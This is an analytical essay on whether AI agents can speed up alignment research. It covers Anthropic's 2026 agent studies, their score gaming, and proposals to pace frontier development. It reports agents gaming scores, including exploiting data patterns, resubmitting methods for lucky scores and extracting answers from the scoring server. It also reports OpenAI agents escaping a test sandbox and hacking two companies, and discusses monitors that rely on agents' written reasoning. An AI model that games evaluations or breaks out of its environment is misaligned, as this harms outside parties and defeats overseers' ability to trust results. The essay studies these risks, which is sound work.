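Alignment researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, as capability researchers do, so an AI that can help one group can usually help the other. Leike acknowledged in 2022 that the minimal AI researcher he proposed might be very similar to a system that sped up AI progress more than alignment. He thought developers would probably automate AI research anyway. Carlsmith adds that developers already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers could speed up that work only slightly.

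*Anti-Slop Interventions?* goes further and suggests that capabilities research and alignment research may have the same goal. If slop is the main danger, an AI that makes fewer mistakes is both more capable and more useful for alignment.

These are good replies to the charge that automating alignment research makes matters worse, but they don't show that alignment research will keep up with capability research. Alignment research has fewer automatic tests, so suppose people must still do 20% of it but only 5% of capability research. By Amdahl's law, AI could then speed up capability research 20-fold but alignment research only fivefold. If new systems arrived 20 times as often, each would get a quarter of the alignment research it gets now.

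Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, so a shortage of chips may slow alignment research less. But when a training run goes wrong, capabilities researchers can fix the problem and try again. If alignment researchers wrongly judge a system safe, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025 in which managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If that was the most they would have given up, AI was making their teams about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Anthropic's research staff later estimated a fourfold gain from a stronger model, but that poll used a different question. Neither poll shows whether AI helps alignment research more or less than capabilities research.

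The outcome also depends on how developers divide their AI workers and chips between capability and alignment work. Carlsmith thinks that even with an excellent automated researcher, developers would probably have to hold back capability work at times so that alignment could catch up.

### What Engelbart's users could see

ARC's programmers could run a program to see whether it worked, and they soon noticed if a command was clumsy or the system kept crashing. People can still misjudge whether a tool saves them time, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, but METR could correct that mistake by timing their work.

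An alignment researcher can also measure whether an AI assistant saves time, but that won't show whether the model they are working on is safe. If that model has only learned to look well behaved, using it every day might just make the researcher more confident that it is safe.

Mistakes also do more harm in alignment research. If ARC built a bad tool, the staff lost some weeks and went back to the old one. If an alignment team wrongly approves a model, that model may help write the tests for the next one. People would also do less and less of the checking themselves. Leike and colleagues expected the person's share of the work to shrink with each round of recursive reward modelling, whereas Engelbart's staff had to understand their tools well enough to build the next ones.

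The nearest equivalent to Engelbart's test is to plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it. The Superalignment team planned to do this with deliberately misaligned models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI's help. This would measure how well researchers find errors, but only the kinds that someone had thought to hide.

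## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Anthropic's two 2026 studies of Claude agents doing alignment research both used tasks whose results a program can score against a known measure. The agents scored higher than human researchers in both studies, although the researchers had far fewer chances to test their ideas. When another group gave agents research questions with no automatic score, the agents did much worse.

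### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one. Developers will face this problem if AI becomes more capable than the people who train it. In 2023 Burns and colleagues, on OpenAI's Superalignment team, proposed studying it early by using a small model in place of the human trainers. A larger model trained this way might copy the small model's mistakes, or it might use what it has already learned to outperform the small model.

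Burns and colleagues measured this with performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the best score is 80%. If the strong model reaches 65% by learning from the teacher, it has recovered five of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the best score despite the teacher's mistakes.

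In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and the student were small open models that had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings, reuse their code, and send its student's answers to a server that returned the PGR.

Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the student would get about 65% of the questions right with the researchers' best method and about 79% with the agents'.

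That is a huge difference, but the agents had several advantages. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. And the agents could submit answers to the server as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on that particular test.

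The server could return a score only because Anthropic knew the right answers. People supervising a model more capable than themselves wouldn't have those answers, so they could use the agents' methods but couldn't repeat the search in the same way.

### Deciding how far to trust the teacher

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

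1. It asks the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. It words the question in several ways and swaps the order of the replies.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, based on how confident the teacher is, how steady the strong model's opinion is, and whether the two agree.
3. It combines both opinions into a probability that each reply is the better one.
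4. It trains the strong model on these probabilities.
5. It uses the trained model's opinions to correct the labels again, and repeats the training.

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of example and prefers reply A, while the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds for A are 60:40 from the teacher and 20:80 from the strong model. Multiplying them gives 3:8, or a 27% chance that A is better. The student therefore learns that B is probably better, although the teacher chose A.

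This is a small improvement loop, since the student from one round helps correct the labels for the next. But it works only if the strong model's own predictions are useful at the start.

### Why the agents started in different places

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as looking at the strong model's inner workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents got no directions. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers, and their final PGR was a little under three times the researchers' 0.23.

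This makes sense because copies of one model are likely to have the same first idea, and nine agents testing the same idea learn little more than one would. Too much guidance also hurt. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they started full experiments without first running a small test of whether the idea could work. They also did worse when given a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

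However, the main comparison involved only one team with directions and one without, so some of the difference could be luck.

### From chat to mathematics, code and a real product

To check whether the agents' methods worked only on one set of data, the researchers used two of the best methods from the chat task to train models to judge answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much poorer for code.

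The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-letter answer, and thought letting it reason first might have worked better.

The technical report identifies the method used in this test as the one with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and an article in The Decoder, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, both call it the agents' most effective method. Anthropic therefore hasn't reported trying the one that reached 0.97. A single failed attempt with a weaker method is not much evidence that the agents' ideas can't work on large models. Still, the near-perfect score on small models had not yet helped anyone train a model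 for real use.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the broader job of fixing ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in small open models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

Four other agents first compiled a survey of published methods. Each researcher agent then proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and submitted its code to a monitoring agent, which checked that the method didn't copy a stronger model or train on test data. If the monitor approved, the researcher trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The team continued until its results stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

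The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that a method closes. It is a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so failing to improve one benchmark makes the whole score zero.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
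| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
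| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The teams worked on different models and benchmarks, so these figures don't show that sycophancy is harder to fix than deception.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large (4.5 for deception and 4.7 for power seeking). The methods nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke another into misbehaving. In two further runs, agents spent a week improving models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters on ten kinds of failure at once.

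These are better tests of transfer than those in the April study, but the fixes may have made the models less capable. All ten models did worse on a test of following instructions after training, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods passed Anthropic's check because it would usually catch only a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. Noise could easily explain one such drop, but probably not a drop in all ten models. The researchers first wrote that the methods preserved general capability. In a later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they changed this to "largely preserving", which fits the data better.

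### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also paid 28 people to propose methods. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

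Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people wrote a plan for Anthropic to run and never saw a result. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and saw a score after every one. A human researcher would normally run an experiment, notice what went wrong and fix it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, but some of those ideas may have needed only a small correction.

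Picking the best of 150 scores also makes a method look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high by chance.

On deception, the agents' best method scored only 20% higher than the best human one. The difference is larger in Anthropic's summary, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. That is because the agents' figure is an average of the winning methods from several runs, while the researchers' figure is an average of all six human ideas, good and bad.

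So an agent that can test its ideas outperforms a person who can't. A fair comparison of their research ability would require letting the people run experiments too. Developers may not wait for that comparison, because an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. They then tested varied starting points on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each kind. Teams in which every agent began with a different human idea explored more widely at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and they finished no higher. The benefit of varied directions in the April study may therefore not apply to other problems.

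The agents still drew heavily on human ideas through the survey of published research, which all of them could read. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In single runs without internet access, agents without the survey closed 21% of the gap, compared with 29% for agents that had it. They mostly improved known methods through trial and error, which is also how a lot of human research is done.

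Sharing results also seemed to help. When the researchers removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%, though this too was a single run. ARC's Journal had a similar purpose, but Engelbart had to make his staff use it.

### A weaker model improves a stronger one

In these experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they were fixing. AI-assisted alignment will eventually need agents to fix models more capable than themselves, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. Anthropic scored each attempt with a Petri audit that covered all ten failures, and rejected attempts that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or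 detect that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closes 72%.

This is the closest either study came to the loop in which each model helps align the next. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was fixing, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 158. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that two points are worth less than half a doubling of software efficiency. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when the gap is wide.

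The comparison with the released model also favors Sonnet 5, which could aim all its training data at the audit, while Anthropic's full training had to address many other failures too. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would persist through further training on other tasks, as it would have to in a real product. They also didn't test whether the improved Opus 4.8 was better at alignment research, so k can't be estimated for this loop.

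### Agents that gamed the score

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their score without solving the problem. In the April study, they exploited patterns in the data, picked out lucky runs, and used the scoring server to learn some of the right answers. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to gaming but had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found other gaps when the researchers closed one.

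In August the researchers had another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' work afterwards, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Two thirds of the agents that cheated had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

A rate of 2.4% means about four attempts among every 150 methods. Because the team reports only a top method, a single attempt that succeeded and went unnoticed could decide the outcome. The monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

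Other agents may not be good enough to catch score gaming in an agent's work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced a benchmark called HackBench and found that current research agents could not reliably locate the gaming in a piece of work.

### Replications, and research without a score

Anthropic released code for both studies, but no outside group appears to have published a replication. The August study isn't an independent check on the April one, because Wen and Kirchner worked on both and the tasks were different.

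The best outside evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents worked on the main research questions from two unpublished papers and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One paper, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and others, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data receives a new kind of data. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that had beaten the 28 researchers. They had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for experiments.

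The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents set up their computers, fixed faults, and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. Their first ideas were close to the authors'. But they gave up on those ideas after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand, and then settled for much weaker claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

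AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticized, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have come out since, so agents might do better now. But it would be hard to explain scores this low by the graders' bias, and the contrast with Anthropic's results is striking because both experiments used the same model.

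Anthropic had suggested that agents might make up for poor research judgment by trying a huge number of ideas. This can work when each idea takes half an hour to test and the test produces a score. An agent that wrongly abandons a good idea after one weak experiment has no such score to correct it, so trying more ideas in the same way would mostly produce more wrong rejections.

### What people still had to do

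In both Anthropic studies, people chose problems that already had an automatic score. Agents have no such score to improve when failures are new or too rare to show up in tests, yet these failures could be among the most dangerous.

People also designed the measures, and this affected the results more than giving the agents research ideas did. Before accepting a benchmark for the August study, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that it tested the right behaviour. They also showed that a single benchmark can be too narrow a measure. Three teams each tried to reduce jailbreaks using one benchmark and did well on it, but on benchmarks they hadn't seen, their winning methods were on average no better than an untrained model. Many of the rejected methods had scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

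Agents can help build benchmarks, but *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people still play a key role, especially in coming up with the idea.

The third job was judging whether a result would hold outside the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep doing this in the early stages of automation, and to keep deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. The August data suggest why judging results is difficult. On a ten-point audit of deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the model trained with a middling method scored 5.4, and the one trained with the winning method scored 5.7. The agents kept raising their benchmark scores, but the later gains didn't make the model any more honest in conversation. In another run, the researchers accepted only unusual ideas, which raised the best sycophancy score from 23% to 34%, but the resulting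 model did worse in the audit.

Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. That may change as the methods become harder to follow.

Testing could also become slower, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each test took two days instead of half an hour, agents with the same computers could try only about a hundredth as many ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

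## Adoption, money and deliberate delay outside the laboratory

Slow tests and scarce reviewers can hold an AI company back from within. ARC also had external problems, because few people on the network adopted NLS and ARC's sponsors stopped paying for research on how the laboratory itself worked. An AI company might similarly need users to show it where its models fail, revenue to pay for computing power, and institutions that can adopt what it produces.

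### How far AI has spread

In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The share of employees can be much higher than the share of businesses because a corner shop and a bank with 200,000 staff each count as one business.

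In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The true share may be higher, because a small gain is hard to pick out in a company's accounts, but that difficulty doesn't explain why the reported share hasn't grown.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect figures like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the adoption of those products by individuals, and their diffusion through the economy. AI has most of its effect in the last stage, when organisations, laws and habits change around it, and there is a limit to how fast people can change them.

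One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Another example is a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. They also cite a finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

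This is a convincing account of why AI has changed most workplaces slowly. It also fits ARC's experience, since the mouse spread without anyone having to reorganise an office, while NLS required reorganisation and didn't spread. But the account mainly concerns when AI will change the economy, and AI companies might improve their models quickly long before then.

### A loop inside one company

The pace of improvement at Anthropic roughly doubled, by METR's estimate, while most American workers were using AI occasionally or not at all. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Deciding who led a piece of work takes some judgment, but that is unlikely to account for such a large rise.

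An AI company can do this because its own engineers use its models all day and notice failures, much as ARC's programmers did with NLS. Engelbart wanted outside users partly because his staff was small. A company with thousands of employees, and automatic tests for much of its work, needs outside users less.

An AI lab still needs outside users in order to learn about jobs its staff don't do. After Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, published his essay, a reader who used AI at work every day said he was seeing nothing like what Patel described and asked whether Patel had a real job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed. He said that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 could already do all office work. An AI that can't learn how a particular insurance office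 works may still be very good at speeding up training code.

AI can also do harm before it is widely adopted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training in response. Neither hacked company had adopted those agents, so slow diffusion did not protect them.

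### Customers and chips

The loop depends on the outside world much more for money. Patel reports that the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026, and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. OpenAI's own cost may be lower, but few employers could pay even a fraction of $1.75 million for every researcher.

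Chips are the other large expense. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies have to keep earning or raising enough money to pay for it.

AI companies have a big advantage over ARC. ARC's clients paid for particular products, and building them took staff away from improving the laboratory's own tools. A customer who pays Anthropic for a better coding agent is paying for the same tool that Anthropic's researchers use, so selling it takes much less effort away from that work.

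Slow diffusion could still affect the loop in this way. If customers saw no effect on their profits and stopped paying, AI companies would have to buy fewer chips. That might take years, because investors pay in advance for growth they expect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Anthropic then went public in November. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore implies a limit on how long a company can keep expanding without widespread, valuable use of its products, but probably not on what it can do in the next year or two.

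### Reviewers at a conference

Theoretical computer science shows what can happen when an institution has to absorb AI's results quickly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, received about 800 papers for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665. If every paper needs three reviews and each reviewer can manage eight, 800 papers would need 300 reviewers and 1,665 would need about 624.

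The STOC 2027 programme committee introduced experimental rules for submissions and reviewing. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Every submission is public, carries its authors' names and needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

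The video is probably the most useful of these rules, because it makes authors do some of the work of understanding before reviewers start. A computer can check a proof in a formal language, but people still have to judge whether the result is interesting and how it relates to other results. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theorists has proposed something similar for hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and test how well the candidate understands them.

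A backlog at STOC hardly slows an AI company. If its agents find an algorithm that makes training cheaper, its engineers can use it without waiting for anyone to accept a paper. Alignment research is different, because people outside the company have a stake in whether a model is safe and may not want to take the company's word for it. If outside reviewers can't keep up, the company can either wait for them or go ahead with less scrutiny.

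### Choosing to go slower

Some people in the industry now want to slow the loop. In June 2026, Anthropic called on AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives.

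The letter urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). This is a smaller request than the letter's title suggests, since the tools would only allow governments and companies to slow down if they ever needed to. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI backed the effort and said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

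Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines possible legislation. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", he writes, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Instead, he would require a developer that trains a much more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

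Anthropic adopted a shorter version, 14 days, as an experiment. Safety and security staff may use the new model straight away, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The company also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That is a real use of the extra time, although the total doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

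### What a wait would do to the loop

A waiting period doesn't stop capability research, because the developer can go on using its older models. Suppose the research for the next model would take D days with the old model, and that the new one makes it s times as fast. Without a wait, the research takes D ÷ s days. With a wait of W days, no longer than D, the old model does the first part and the new one does the rest:

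W + (D − W) ÷ s

A wait of W days therefore adds W × (1 − 1/s) days if the new model is s times as fast. If the model is 20% faster, a 90-day wait adds 15 days. If it is ten times as fast, the same wait adds 81 days. The rule adds little delay while AI's help is modest and slows the loop most when the loop is strongest, which is when the rule's supporters would want it to.

Alignment researchers could use the new model throughout. The table assumes that D is 120 days and that the new model makes both kinds of research twice as fast.

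| Wait | Days until the research for the next model is done | Alignment research in that time, compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 |
| 14 days | 67 | 1.12 times |
| 60 days | 90 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 105 | 1.75 times |

People would also get more days to read and judge the results, which they can't get by using a model. But a short wait allows few slow tests. If each test takes two days and depends on the result of the one before, a team can run seven in 14 days and 45 in 90.

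Over many rounds, a wait works like the time ARC's staff needed to learn each new version of NLS. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 models a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. If each model doubled software efficiency, four models would make software 16 times as efficient and 26 would make it 67 million times as efficient. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore hardly slow a runaway loop, but a 90-day wait could slow it a lot.

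A developer could weaken the limit's effect without violating it. The developer could keep making its approved model faster and cheaper to run, or improve new ones in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". It could also save up ideas and try them all on the day the wait ends.

The exemption for safety work carries its own risk, because the newest and least understood model helps judge how safe AI is before people have had much time to test the model. If that model is scheming, alignment research is a bad first task to give it. Developers could limit it to work that people can check, such as finding security flaws, until they understand it better.

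A fixed wait also ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned enough. Amodei's fifth principle would address this problem by blocking models whose safety hadn't improved along with their capabilities. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal the same day, asking laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Someone would still have to judge that proof, which is the part of alignment research people find hardest.

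### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the wait is far too short. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it will need six more generations to get beyond human control. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days, generously assuming that nothing advances during the waits. If the old models kept working and each new one was twice as fast, the delay would be only 42 days.

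Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification with Amodei and others, would also pause progress on the algorithms of the most advanced AI, rather than only slow it, until alignment and security are ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

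David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objects from the other direction. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

AI companies don't need permission to slow down, and Anthropic has slowed down a little without it. But each company may fear that its rivals will carry on. Even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down, each can do better by racing, whatever the others do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei wants a 60 to 90 day wait for everyone but has adopted only 14 days for his own company. One would expect this if competition limits how far a single company will go, but also if Anthropic would rather not go slower. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed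 limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial".

VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. The charge is somewhat plausible for mandatory audits and testing, which large companies can afford more easily, although Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would hurt the company with the best model most and give the others time to catch up.

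In September, Karpf made a better version of the complaint. He asked who should set the pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's later plan partly answers him by giving the decision to a government agency, but government is slow. Amodei had himself compared political institutions, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress would have to pass the law, and the agency would have to hire people who understood the models, while the models kept improving.

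China is another obstacle. Parekh writes that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would shorten that lead by 45 days per generation, and the lead would be gone after four to eight generations if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. Amodei wants to preserve the lead with export controls on chips, and to coordinate with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He is more worried that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence.

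### Forecasts that depend on these limits

The value of a delay depends on how soon AI could do AI research without people, and Patel shortened his estimate of this in 2026. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

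His main reason was mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. About two years later an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true. A company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter.

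This is a strong argument that AI will produce plenty of useful ideas for AI research, but it is less relevant to testing them. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while testing an idea for training a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks. Patel's forecast therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative enough or companies keep earning enough to pay for large ones. It depends much less on whether ordinary office workers learn to use AI.

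Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, even though he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's estimates from a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

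Erdil had explained his caution in an earlier discussion. The second-hand *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* says he thought acting independently in the world might be much harder than specialised skills. Fast progress in mathematics would then be a poor guide to the rest of a researcher's job, such as deciding what to do next without a score to go by. But his forecasts have become shorter too. In 2025 he and a colleague told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) would take another three decades.

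Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.
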